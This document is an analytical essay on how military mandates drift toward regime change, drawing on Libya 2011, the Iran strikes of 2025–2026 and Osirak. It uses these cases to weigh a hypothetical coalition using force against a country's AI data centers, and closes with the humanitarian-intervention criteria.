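The bombing began on 19 March, while leaders were meeting in Paris to discuss the resolution. French jets destroyed vehicles advancing on Benghazi, and American and British ships and submarines fired more than 110 cruise missiles at air defenses. By the next day Gaddafi's troops had pulled back from Benghazi. Liam Fox, then the British defence secretary, later spoke of the momentum that came out of the Paris meeting and the first French flights (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016).

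The emergency that had persuaded the Council ended almost at once, but civilians were still in danger. Gaddafi had not kept the ceasefire he promised on 18 March. His forces were still shelling Misrata, a city of 400,000 people in the west, and fighting over Ajdabiya, south of Benghazi. NATO therefore had a good case for continuing when it took command of the whole operation on 31 March.

In April, the African Union's mediation committee offered a way to end the fighting by proposing a ceasefire, humanitarian access and talks about a transition. The Council had mentioned the committee with approval in paragraph 2 of the resolution, as part of a search for dialogue leading to political reforms. A delegation led by President Jacob Zuma of South Africa met Gaddafi in Tripoli on 10 April and announced that he had accepted the plan. The rebel council in Benghazi rejected it the next day because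 it would have left him in power.

The rebels had good reason to distrust another ceasefire from Gaddafi. The problem lay more with NATO, which could have made its support conditional on their accepting a monitored truce. It did not, so the rebels could refuse to negotiate without losing NATO's air support.

Three days later the allies set out their terms. In NATO's *Statement on Libya* (2011), issued in Berlin on 14 April, foreign ministers promised to keep up the pressure until Gaddafi's government met three conditions:

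- an end to all attacks and threats of attack against civilians
- a verified withdrawal of its forces to their bases, including from a list of named towns
- full humanitarian access to everyone in Libya who needed help

These conditions were good by the standard of Kosovo, since observers could have checked two of them and Gaddafi could have met all three and stayed in office. But the same statement endorsed a call for him to leave power. On the same day, the White House released *Libya's Pathway to Peace*, a newspaper article by the American, British and French leaders, Obama, Cameron and Sarkozy. They wrote that their mandate was to protect civilians and "is not to remove Qaddafi by force". A few paragraphs later they wrote that "so long as Qaddafi is in power, NATO must maintain its operations".

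That sentence changed the war more than any decision about targets. Under the Berlin conditions, Gaddafi could have ended the bombing by pulling back his army, but under the leaders' version it would have continued even if he had done everything NATO asked. He lost his main reason to comply, and the three conditions no longer gave either side a way out of the war. NATO still formally kept them. In a statement reprinted by the Instituto de Relaciones Internacionales (2011), it extended the operation for 90 days from 27 June and strongly reaffirmed the Berlin goals.

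Russia accused NATO of mission creep that same week, and NATO denied it. From 19 April NATO announced strikes on command centers in Tripoli. On 25 April a strike hit Gaddafi's compound there, and on 30 April another killed one of his sons, Saif al-Arab, and reportedly three grandchildren. NATO said it attacked places from which the government directed its forces, and never individuals. Cameron said the 30 April strike was in line with the mandate. Vladimir Putin, then Russia's prime minister, said the coalition had no right to kill Gaddafi. In May General Sir David Richards, the head of Britain's armed forces, publicly urged NATO to widen its targets to include infrastructure, as it had in Serbia.

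Foreign support for the rebels grew over the summer. France admitted in June that it had parachuted weapons to them, and Qatar sent arms, trainers and hundreds of soldiers. NATO surveillance and closer coordination helped the rebels reach Tripoli in August. On 24 August, reports emerged that special forces from Britain, France, Italy, Jordan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had been operating on the ground.

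NATO's campaign fitted its mandate to protect civilians least well at the end of the war. After Tripoli fell, the rebels besieged Sirte, Gaddafi's home town. The civilians in danger there lived among his supporters, but NATO was helping the attackers and kept bombing the defenders. On 20 October its aircraft hit a convoy leaving the city, and rebels found Gaddafi nearby and killed him. A week later, the Security Council voted in Resolution 2016 to end the authorization. A UN inquiry afterwards examined some of NATO's strikes.

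### Could civilians be safe while Gaddafi ruled?

No court routinely interprets Security Council resolutions, so the states using force initially decide for themselves what they may do. Henderson (2011), a British legal scholar, described interpretation as an obvious problem that people had avoided discussing since 2003, when the United States and Britain argued that old resolutions against Iraq still permitted an invasion.

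Paragraph 4 of Resolution 1973 authorized force to protect "civilian populated areas" as well as civilians. Dapo Akande, an international lawyer, wrote on a University of Oxford blog in March 2011 that this wording made the objectives broader than people commonly thought. Benghazi was a civilian populated area, although it was full of armed rebels. On this reading, states could defend the city without distinguishing fighters from civilians, and could attack forces that threatened it from some distance.

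Defending the whole campaign takes a longer argument. Its defenders note that the Council authorized force against threats as well as attacks. They argue that Gaddafi's government was such a threat, because he had promised to show no mercy, and that it would remain one as long as he commanded an army, because he had already announced a ceasefire and broken it. On this view, removing him was a necessary measure, perhaps the only one that could work. Obama and his two allies made a version of this argument when they wrote that the towns that had resisted would face "a fearful vengeance" if he stayed in power.

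The argument has some force, because a government that has just shelled its own cities is unlikely to keep them safe. But the claim that only removing the government would protect civilians is weak. By that reasoning, states could keep attacking any government that had once threatened its people until it fell, and permission to protect civilians would become permission to overthrow the government without anyone voting for it. The claim also fits poorly with the rest of the text. In paragraph 2, the Council had called for a dialogue leading to political reforms, and it is hard to see who would have joined that dialogue if states were already free to remove one side.

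Ulfstein and Christiansen (2013), in *The Legality of the NATO Bombing in Libya*, accept that NATO acted within the mandate when it protected civilians, but conclude that operations aimed at overthrowing Gaddafi were an illegal use of force. They rely partly on a 2010 opinion in which the International Court of Justice treated what Council members say when they adopt a resolution as evidence of its meaning. The statements of 17 March support their conclusion, since the members who voted yes spoke of protecting civilians and none proposed removing a government by force. Wittig's remark counts against it, but he was explaining an abstention and called for a political transition.

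A test based on purpose is hard to apply to a single strike, because destroying a headquarters in Tripoli could both stop the shelling of Misrata and weaken the government. Most strikes up to the summer probably passed the test on either reading. The air support at Sirte did not, because the people most obviously threatening a populated area there were NATO's partners. Akande had already raised the problem by the end of March, asking in the University of Oxford's *Does SC Resolution 1973 Permit Coalition Military Support for the Libyan Rebels* whether states could give close air support to rebels advancing into towns that Gaddafi held.

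Arming the rebels raised a narrower dispute. According to Henderson, American diplomats had added "notwithstanding" to the draft, and Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, read it as overriding the arms embargo. Britain agreed. Read literally, the word lifts the embargo for measures that protect civilians. That would cover rifles for people defending Misrata, but it is much less clear that it would cover weapons for a march on the capital.

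Kuperman (2013) argues in *A Model Humanitarian Intervention* and in *Lessons from Libya*, a Belfer Center policy brief, that NATO's main aim was to overthrow Gaddafi. His evidence is that NATO attacked retreating forces, bombed others in Sirte where they threatened no civilians, and kept helping the rebels when they rejected ceasefires. He estimates that the war was about to end in March, after six weeks and roughly 1,000 deaths, but that with NATO's help it lasted another seven months and killed at least 7,000 more people.

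The evidence about NATO's conduct is stronger than the estimate, because nobody can know what would have happened in Benghazi without the intervention. Kuperman argues that Gaddafi had not massacred civilians in the towns he had already retaken, and that his troops in Misrata aimed at fighters, since only 30 of the 949 people wounded there in the first seven weeks were women or children. That low figure makes indiscriminate shelling less likely, but it doesn't show that the wounded were combatants, because male civilians were more likely than women or children to be out on the streets during an uprising.

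Kuperman's explanation of why aims grow deserves more attention than his estimate of the death toll. He argues that governments justify a war to voters and allies by describing the enemy leader as a monster, and then cannot accept a settlement that leaves him any power, even when it would be the quickest way to protect people. Obama and his colleagues had written that it was "unthinkable" that Gaddafi could play a part in a future government, so supporting the African Union's plan would have embarrassed them.

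*Who Lost Libya*, a 2015 Foreign Affairs article by Derek Chollet and Ben Fishman, who had both worked on Libya in the Obama administration, blames Gaddafi for turning civilian protection into regime change. It describes a tightly limited operation meant to produce a ceasefire and a political transition. UN, African and Russian envoys all tried to negotiate, but he would not step down. This argument implies that NATO was demanding his departure, because his refusal could prolong the war only if leaving office was a condition for ending it. Neither the Council nor the Berlin terms had made it one. *Don't Blame NATO for Libya*, in The National Interest, has a better reply to Kuperman. It argues that any chance of a gradual, bloodless transition ended when the rebellion began, and that Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam, the supposed reformer, joined in the repression. If so, a negotiated peace was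 unlikely even without NATO.

### What the British committee found

The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee published its report on the war in September 2016. Cameron had declined to testify. The committee found that the government had failed to analyze the nature of the rebellion, had overstated the threat to civilians by taking Gaddafi's rhetoric at face value, and had not recognized how many Islamist militants were among the rebels. It judged that if the main purpose was to protect Benghazi, the coalition had achieved that in less than 24 hours. By the summer of 2011, the committee wrote, the limited intervention had "drifted into an opportunist policy of regime change".

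The chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee asked Lord Richards whether he had wanted to stop once Benghazi was safe. Richards said that was not quite accurate, but that he had tried to build checkpoints into the campaign so that "politics could reassert itself". He also testified that protecting civilians had turned into regime change almost inevitably as the campaign gathered momentum. The general had planned for pauses but then asked for more targets in May, which is good evidence of drift. Nobody with the authority to use the pauses had much reason to do so.

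The report also has material that looks more like pretext. It quotes an email to Clinton from her adviser Sidney Blumenthal, relaying what French intelligence officers had told others about President Sarkozy's motives. They said he wanted a larger share of Libya's oil, more French influence in North Africa and a stronger position in French politics. These claims reached the committee at third hand and do not establish that France would have gone to war without the threat to Benghazi.

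In its reply that November, the government insisted that its objective had always been clear. Wired-Gov's *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions* reports the government's explanation that ministers began to consider regime change only in June 2011, once Gaddafi's government had "lost all legitimacy". The committee answered that Cameron had called in April for a future without Gaddafi. Events in March further weaken the government's account. Britain's ambassador told the Security Council on 17 March that the Libyan government had lost its legitimacy, and the week before, Cameron had agreed with Obama that Gaddafi should go.

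The committee wrote with five years of hindsight, when Libya had two rival governments and the Islamic State held Sirte. In *The imperfect nature of the UK's Libya report* (The National, 2016), the analyst H. A. Hellyer called the committee's report commendable in many ways but critically flawed. The report's claim about Benghazi is its least certain because, like Kuperman's estimate, it rests on a guess about what Gaddafi would have done. Its account of how British policy shifted is well supported by documents and testimony.

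### The words that stretched and the words that held

The phrases "under threat of attack" and "all necessary measures" in Resolution 1973 gave the coalition most of its freedom to act. Each government could decide for itself what was necessary to remove the threat and how long the threat lasted, which could be as long as Gaddafi's government still had an army. "Civilian populated areas" extended protection to rebel-held towns, including the fighters inside them, and "notwithstanding" created an exception to the arms embargo.

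The ban on an occupation force held. No foreign army took over any part of Libya, although small teams of special forces entered, which the text did not clearly forbid. Journalists and satellites can see an occupation force, and no government could easily call an armored division something else. But the ban was never tested much. It was easy to keep because the intervening states already wanted that limit for themselves. After Iraq and Afghanistan, their leaders had no wish to occupy another country, and the rebels supplied the infantry.

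The coalition removed the government, the only authority that controlled Libya's arsenal, and had ruled out replacing it, so no foreign force was there to guard the weapons. Kuperman reports that up to 15,000 portable anti-aircraft missiles were still unaccounted for in 2012. Some of Gaddafi's arms went to Islamist groups in neighboring countries.

The two AI data centers in the earlier example would raise the same problem. If the Council authorized all necessary measures against "the threat" of superintelligence, a coalition that drifted from bombing the buildings to overthrowing the government could claim that the wording covered both. The overthrow would also leave the surviving chips and copies of the trained models in a country with nobody in charge, and anyone could carry the models out on a few hard drives.

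The government under attack would also know what happened in Libya. Gaddafi gave up his nuclear weapons program in 2003 and lost power eight years later to rebels with American air support. Within days of the first strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry described the disarmament deal as a way of weakening a country before attacking it. A government asked to surrender its chips could reasonably want to know what would protect it afterwards.

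### The Syrian votes

Syria's government began shooting protesters the same month the bombing of Libya started. On 4 October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution condemning the repression. The draft only raised the possibility of later measures such as sanctions, and did not authorize force. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council that Syria "cannot be considered in the Council separately from the Libyan experience". The two countries vetoed further drafts in February and July 2012.

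Russia and China's explanation was convenient, since they might well have protected Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, in any case. Russia sold weapons to Syria and had a naval facility at Tartus, and both countries had vetoed resolutions on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, years before the intervention in Libya.

The behavior of other Council members is better evidence of Libya's effect. South Africa had voted for Resolution 1973 and asked states to implement its letter and spirit. In October 2011 it abstained on a draft resolution on Syria, along with Brazil, India and Lebanon, and complained that states had abused the Libyan resolutions and gone far beyond them. Unlike Russia, South Africa had no base in Syria to protect. The following month, Brazil proposed closer monitoring of authorized force. The sponsors of the next Syria draft then added a statement that nothing in it authorized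 military measures under Article 42. In February 2012 it received 13 of 15 votes, including those of India and South Africa, but Russia and China vetoed it.

The Libya intervention made several uncommitted governments suspicious of open-ended wording, though adding a plain sentence that ruled out force won two of them back. It also gave Russia and China a reason to object that other countries found respectable, and no redrafting removed it. Ulfstein and Christiansen had warned that overstepping the mandate could damage the credibility of future efforts to stop mass atrocities. The Council authorized force in Mali in 2012 and the Central African Republic in 2013, but with the consent of the governments there. In the decade after Libya, it did not authorize force against any functioning government that objected. A coalition would need that kind of authorization if a country refused to shut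 down its AI facilities.

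## Iran 2025–2026: from strikes on nuclear sites to a wider war

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and eight months later they started a much larger war against Iran. This is the closest precedent for a coalition disabling AI facilities, because the stated purpose was to stop a technology by destroying the buildings that housed it. The American bombing in June lasted one night. The war that began on 28 February 2026 opened with the killing of Iran's supreme leader and is still going on. The Security Council authorized neither operation, and no alliance voted on targets as NATO had in Kosovo. The case therefore shows how war aims can expand without a mandate, but not whether a good mandate would have limited them.

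### Twelve days in June 2025

Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, which raises the share of the isotope that splits easily. Power reactors need up to about 5 percent and bombs about 90 percent. By June 2025 Iran had roughly 970 pounds (440 kilograms) at 60 percent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further, though it denied wanting any. The US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could produce the weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb in probably less than a week and build a usable weapon in two to four months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House offers shifting rationales for war with Iran*.

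On 12 June Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day and the inspectors never went.

Israel struck nuclear sites, air defenses and missile bases, and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June American bombers dropped 30,000-pound bombs on the underground enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran responded by firing 14 missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire took effect on 24 June.

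The American attack was about as limited in its targets as such an attack can be. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the mission was not about regime change, but President Trump asked online the same day why there shouldn't be one.

Trump and Hegseth also said that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear ambitions. The bombing did destroy or badly damage the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about. But Iran had been making centrifuges for years and was probably storing some elsewhere, people familiar with the intelligence told the Inquirer. After the strikes, American agencies estimated that Iran would need four to eight months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a warhead, without repairing the damaged sites. Before the bombing, it would have needed a week. The delay was useful, but Iran had not lost the ability to build a bomb.

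The bombing also left outsiders knowing much less about Iran's nuclear program. IAEA inspectors left Iran in July 2025, and Iran has not let them back into any of the sites bombed in June. In November 2026 the agency still did not know where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). IAEA director Rafael Grossi believes that much of the 60 percent uranium is in tunnels at Isfahan, but nobody has been able to check.

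### The attack of 28 February 2026

At the end of December 2025 Iranians began protesting across the country, and in January the security forces killed thousands of protesters. Human rights monitors counted more than 7,000 dead, and some estimates reach 30,000. Trump told the protesters that help was on its way, but none came. By February his government was negotiating with Iran about uranium while assembling its largest force in the region since the invasion of Iraq.

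Arab Center Washington DC's *Epic Fury* (2026) suggests the talks may have been a way to buy time. It cites reports that American and Israeli planners were ready to attack on 21 February but waited another week, largely because of bad weather, while negotiations continued. It also says Iran had agreed to send all its enriched uranium abroad and accept strict oversight. If so, the United States was close to an agreement that would have achieved what it had tried to achieve by bombing.

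On 28 February, an Israeli strike supported by American intelligence killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, who had ruled Iran since 1989. An American strike the same day apparently hit a girls' school next to a Revolutionary Guard base, killing 175 people, most of them children. In preliminary findings, the Pentagon blamed outdated intelligence, a mistake much like the one that led NATO to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

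The nuclear program was supposedly a main reason for the war, yet after three days and more than a thousand airstrikes, the attackers had left the main nuclear sites largely alone. Grossi saw no major military activity against them, and the damage at Natanz looked fairly minor. The first strikes targeted Iran's leaders, missiles and command network. This order may have been sensible, since the nuclear sites were already damaged and Iran could retaliate with its missiles. But it was very different from June, when American aircraft attacked only nuclear sites.

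Meanwhile the explanations kept changing. Most of the statements below come from the Inquirer, the Arab Center and D'Alessandra's *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| January | Trump | Helping Iranian protesters |
| 28 February | Trump | Ending the nuclear threat, destroying missiles and breaking up allied militias, after which Iranians should take over their government |
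| 2 March | Trump | Stopping missiles that would "soon" reach the United States |
| 2 March | Hegseth | Destroying the conventional weapons that shielded Iran's nuclear plans, in what was not a "regime change war" |
| 2 March | Marco Rubio, secretary of state | Acting before Iran could hit US forces in response to a coming Israeli attack |
| 6 March | Trump | "Unconditional surrender" |
| 10 March | Mike Waltz, ambassador to the UN | Defending the United States and Israel in a conflict already under way |
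| Late March | Trump | Reopening the Strait of Hormuz |

Several of these aims fit badly with the facts. Trump had said for months that the nuclear program was gone. US intelligence had reported that Iran might have a missile able to reach America by 2035 if it decided to build one, which is later than "soon" suggests. The killing of protesters had peaked more than a month before the bombing, so the bombing could punish it but came too late to prevent it. The missile argument was stronger when applied to American bases and allies. A former intelligence official told the Inquirer that American spy agencies were worried by how fast Iran had rebuilt its missile force since June.

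It is less clear whether the United States wanted regime change. D'Alessandra thinks it was probably not the main American purpose. American strikes fell mostly on military targets, Trump talked about working with someone from the old government, and he backed away from a plan to arm Kurdish fighters. But Israel openly attacked political leaders, struck a building where clerics were meeting to choose Khamenei's successor, and for a time vowed to continue until the government fell.

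The distinction cannot have meant much in Tehran. The United States helped kill the head of state in the first hours and called on the population to take over, and Hegseth's denial two days later could hardly undo that. When two states attack together, the target has to prepare for the aims of the more ambitious one. A ten-member coalition acting against dangerous AI development would have the same trouble convincing anyone that its aims were narrow if one member wanted the target's government removed.

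### Fighting over a strait that had been open

Iran responded with missiles and drones against Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, where its targets included ports, energy plants and data centers. It also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf through which much of the world's oil passes. Ships had been using the strait freely in February, and reopening it became an American aim only because of the war. By the end of March it was one of Washington's main demands, and Trump was threatening to destroy Iran's power plants if the strait stayed shut.

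Pakistan brokered a ceasefire on 8 April. Talks then failed, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports. On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum meant to end the war within 60 days, but the truce collapsed on 8 July after attacks on shipping, and the blockade resumed the following week.

In early December 2026, the two sides still exchange strikes, but far less intensely than in March (ABC News, *Ball in America's court, Araghchi says amid stalled peace talks*, 2026). CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported on 3 December that the blockade had turned back 163 commercial vessels. After the Republicans' heavy losses in the November elections, Zengerle's *Can a new US Congress mean an end to the Iran war?* (2026) noted that Trump says both that he has won and that the war will go on.

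Iran's government remains in power under Khamenei's son Mojtaba. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (July 2026) found that the war had not brought about regime change or surrender, and that Iran could still launch missiles and drones across the region. Tehran still refused to give up enrichment, and it now also refused to give up control of the strait, so the two governments disagree about more than they did before the bombing.

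Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in December that whenever Iran negotiated with the Americans, they either started a war halfway through or broke the agreement. He has an interest in saying so, but both campaigns did begin while the two countries were in talks. Iran will therefore have less reason to trust the next American offer to stop bombing in exchange for uranium.

### The dispute over the law

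Without a Council resolution, the two attackers had only self-defense to rely on. D'Alessandra concludes that the February attack was unlawful. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and military lawyer who teaches at Duke University, defends it in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026). They disagree about whether a war was already under way, whether a threat was imminent and whether the massacre of protesters could justify force.

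Dunlap argues that the United States and Iran were already at war, so Washington did not need to show a new threat. He cites people who date the war to the 1979 seizure of the American embassy. He also points to the deaths of 603 US troops in Iraq, which the Pentagon attributes to Iran-backed militias, and to more than 170 militia attacks on American forces between October 2023 and early 2024. Waltz made a similar argument to the Security Council. D'Alessandra answers that an armed conflict is a matter of fact and that the United States and Iran were not fighting on 27 February. She also doubts Israel's version of the argument, because the ceasefire of June 2025 had largely held.

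Dunlap replies that a conflict lasts until a "general conclusion of peace", a phrase from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. But the tribunal was deciding how long the laws of war continue to govern how people fight, not how long a state may keep launching new attacks. If its test covered new attacks, the United States could lawfully have bombed Tehran on any day since 1979.

Dunlap also quotes two law professors, Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie, who argue that the right of self-defense lasts until Iran's "willingness or capacity" to attack ends. Bombing can reduce a country's capacity, but its willingness depends on who governs it and what they think. If the war can end only when that willingness does, the legal argument comes very close to including regime change as an aim from the start.

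On imminence, Dunlap relies on the last-chance argument that American officials have used for terrorists. Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law of cyber operations, also accepted it. Rubio said that in 12 to 18 months Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could act against its nuclear program. Dunlap adds that Iran's air defenses were weak after June and might soon recover.

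D'Alessandra accepts that some lawyers read imminence this way but finds no evidence that Iran was about to attack. She quotes two Israeli scholars, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, who had treated the nuclear threat as an important argument for the June 2025 strikes but found that argument weaker in 2026 because those strikes had set the program back. Dunlap's evidence about air defenses shows that February was a convenient time to attack, not that it was the last possible time, and Rubio's own estimate left at least a year. Israel and the United States had also relied on a last-chance argument in June 2025, and an argument that can be used again eight months later is a weak limit on the use of force.

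Rubio's remark about Israel raised the separate question of whether the United States could strike first to protect its troops if Iran was going to retaliate for an Israeli attack. The legal scholar Eliav Lieblich says no, because a state cannot claim to be pre-empting the response to an attack it is helping to carry out. It would first have to stop helping and try to talk its partner out of the attack.

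Dunlap thinks the killing of protesters may be one of the rare cases in which mass killing justifies force without Security Council authorization, and cites Kosovo. Britain is one of the few governments that accept such a right, and even it requires that force be the only practicable way to save lives and serve no other purpose. A campaign against Iran's missiles and navy, weeks after the worst killing, does not meet that standard.

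D'Alessandra's argument is the stronger one, though she wrote within a month of the first strike, when much of the intelligence was still secret. Many American allies seem to have agreed with her. They refused to let US forces launch attacks from bases on their territory, and some offered help only with defending the Gulf states.

The February war had no mandate, so critics could not show that it exceeded one. Critics of the Libya intervention could compare NATO's conduct with paragraph 4 of Resolution 1973, but critics of the Iran war can compare it only with officials' statements, which kept changing. The closest thing to a written mandate was the letter to the Security Council that Article 51 requires, which Waltz sent ten days after the bombing began.

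### Why the strikes did not settle it

The June strikes went roughly as planned but still led to a bigger war, probably in part because bombing leaves much of a nuclear program intact. A bomb can wreck a hall full of centrifuges, but most of the engineers, designs and spare parts survive, and the government now has a better reason to want a weapon. The attacker can live with the danger, negotiate with a government that trusts it less than before, or bomb again. After each round of bombing, a larger share of what remains is knowledge, which strikes on buildings can't destroy. At some point an official will argue that only a different government will solve the problem.

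Iran fits this explanation only in part. By February, the IAEA had no evidence that Iran had resumed enrichment, and Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American research group, told the Inquirer there was no sign of Iran "rebuilding anything". But its missile force had recovered, and the attackers' fears had returned. With the inspectors gone, no one could disprove Trump's claim that Iran was rebuilding its nuclear program. Other causes had little to do with the June strikes. Israel's prime minister lobbied for a joint attack, Iran's government looked weak after the protests, and in early January American forces had seized the president of Venezuela with little trouble.

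Iraq offers a longer record. In June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad, before it had started running. Admirers credit the raid with keeping the bomb from Saddam Hussein. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical path. Ten years later, after a great deal of waste, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

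In her account of Iraq before the raid, which The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarizes, the program was drifting, political support for a weapon was inconsistent, and the reactor was badly suited to making one. After the raid, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. The article credits the political scientist Scott Silverstone with the term "preventive war paradox" for this pattern, in which a successful strike leaves the attacker less safe in the long run.

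Dismantling Iraq's nuclear program took the Gulf War of 1991, which Saddam brought on by invading Kuwait, and then years of UN inspections. In 2003 the United States invaded and overthrew him, partly on the false claim that he had restarted the program. Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor is hardly to blame for an invasion 22 years later. But the final argument for removing Saddam was about what he wanted and what he might be hiding, and destroying a reactor had done nothing about either.

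Nobody can know what Iraq would have done if Israel had not bombed Osirak. Saddam might have decided to build a bomb anyway, in which case the slower path was a gain. A single case also proves little, and the Syrian case suggests the opposite. Israel destroyed a reactor there in 2007, Syria never rebuilt it, and no wider war followed. Syria had depended on North Korean help, which made the reactor hard to replace. Israel also said nothing in public for years, so President Assad could pretend that little had happened.

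The Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* is about right in concluding that strikes may halt a program for a time but don't reliably produce the result the attacker wants, and that they can push the work underground while giving the attacker a false sense of security. The effects of a strike seem to last longest when the target depended on foreigners for something it cannot replace, but by 2025 Iran made its own centrifuges.

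Research on why states attack nuclear programs suggests that attackers usually fear the other government from the start. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, examined every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear program or seriously considered it. They found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other government might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. If so, bombing the facilities addresses only part of the attacker's worry, because the government it distrusts is still in power and probably angrier.

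### Chips, copies and the next strike

Advanced AI chips are much harder to make than centrifuges. Only a few companies can manufacture them, so most countries must import them. If a coalition destroyed 100,000 chips in such a country and kept new ones out, the country might need years to replace them, and the effects could last longer than those of the strike on Natanz. China makes its own chips, so this advantage would be much smaller there.

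Chips that survive a strike grow more useful as algorithms improve. In the earlier example, trucks removed half of a site's 100,000 chips before the bombing. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then within eight months the 50,000 surviving chips could do as much as all 100,000 could on the day of the strike. This assumes that the country's researchers keep up with the field, which some of them would.

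The nearest equivalent to Iran's enriched uranium is the trained model, a set of files that took months of computing to produce. Developers also save copies of an unfinished model during training so that a power failure does not erase their progress. If one of those copies was in another city, they could resume training from it on other chips after a bombing.

Inspectors can at least hope to account for Iran's uranium, because they weighed it before the war and it cannot be copied. If a country targeted over its AI development handed over one copy of a model and swore that it had no others, the coalition could not tell whether that was true. No government could prove that it had met a demand to surrender every copy, so a war fought for that demand would have no obvious end.

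A government's intent might change, as seems to have happened in Iraq. The data centers might belong to a company, and the government might have been only mildly interested in its work. Once foreign aircraft had bombed them, the government could well decide that advanced AI was a matter of national survival, take over the project and move it somewhere harder to find. Killing or replacing the country's leaders would not help much, since the engineers would still have the knowledge and much of it would be in published papers.

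The coalition would then be in the same position as Israel and the United States in the winter of 2025. After a successful strike, it would have no inspectors on the ground and would be relying on satellite pictures of buildings that might contain chips. Its members would disagree about what the pictures showed, and those who had wanted a larger war all along would be the most certain of their interpretation.

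## Tests for deciding whether force is justified

A coalition that wants to limit a war could start by agreeing on questions every member must answer before anyone attacks. The best-developed questions come from the debate over humanitarian intervention, the use of force to protect people in another country from mass killing. Diplomats and scholars drew them up after Kosovo, partly to stop strong states from using good causes as an excuse for force. Governments could have applied them to Libya in 2011 and to Iran in 2025 and 2026, but no rule required them to.

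### Six criteria, then five

In 2000 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, asked governments how they should respond to another Rwanda if humanitarian intervention really was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty. Canada created the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS) to answer him. Its chairmen were Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, and Mohamed Sahnoun, an Algerian diplomat. Its twelve members included Klaus Naumann, one of NATO's senior generals during the Kosovo war.

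ICISS's *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001) argued that every state has a duty to protect its own people, and that other states take on this duty if it cannot or will not do so. It proposed six criteria for using force to that end. Kofi Annan's high-level panel on security threats, which included ICISS co-chair Gareth Evans, turned these into five tests for the Security Council in *A More Secure World* (United Nations, 2004).

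| Commission, 2001 | Panel, 2004 |
|---|---|
| Just cause: large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing, under way or imminently likely | Seriousness of threat: harm to states or people, clear and serious enough to justify force |
| Right intention: the main purpose is to halt or avert human suffering | Proper purpose: the main purpose is to halt or avert the threat |
| Last resort: reasonable grounds for believing that lesser measures would fail | Last resort: the same |
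| Proportional means: the minimum scale, duration and intensity needed | Proportional means: the same |
| Reasonable prospects: a fair chance of success without making things worse | Balance of consequences: the same |
| Right authority: the Security Council, if it will act | No separate test, since the panel was advising the Council |

The panel's first test is much broader than that of ICISS. ICISS would allow force only against mass killing or ethnic cleansing, and explicitly excluded lesser abuses such as jailing political opponents. The panel's test covers any sufficiently serious danger, including one that is not yet imminent, if the Security Council approves. A coalition worried about superintelligence would therefore prefer the panel's 2004 test.

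The United Nations panel did not think its tests would produce agreement with "push-button predictability". It hoped they would make consensus in the Council more likely and states less willing to bypass it. An article published by the Hoover Institution called this idealism that ignored the incentives that states respond to. The Strategist's *When may states use force?* reports that people now very widely accept the five tests as conditions of moral and political legitimacy. A government can easily accept them, though, because nobody can make it show that its use of force meets them.

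### Why the 2005 summit left the criteria out

Annan wanted the Security Council to adopt the tests in a resolution. At the World Summit in September 2005, heads of state endorsed the responsibility to protect without the tests. Their text limits the principle to genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and lets states use force only through the Council, "on a case-by-case basis". New Lines Institute's *The Responsibility to Protect and the New Moral Minimum* describes the outcome as both a license to protect more people and a "procedural leash" on intervening too much. But the only procedural limit is a Council vote, and members may consider whatever they like before voting.

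Bellamy (2008), in *The Responsibility to Protect and the Problem of Military Intervention*, reports that the criteria were lost in the diplomacy before the summit. Two groups opposed them, for opposite reasons. The United States did not want rules that could limit its freedom to decide when to fight, or create an expectation that it would fight where it had no interests. China and Russia feared that a list of conditions would let a coalition declare them satisfied and go to war without the Council. Many developing countries shared that fear. India's ambassador warned against using the responsibility to protect to justify "military humanism", and Bellamy reports that many governments still saw it in 2008 as a "Trojan horse" for unilateral intervention. The American and British invasion of Iraq in 2003 had given them good reason for that suspicion.

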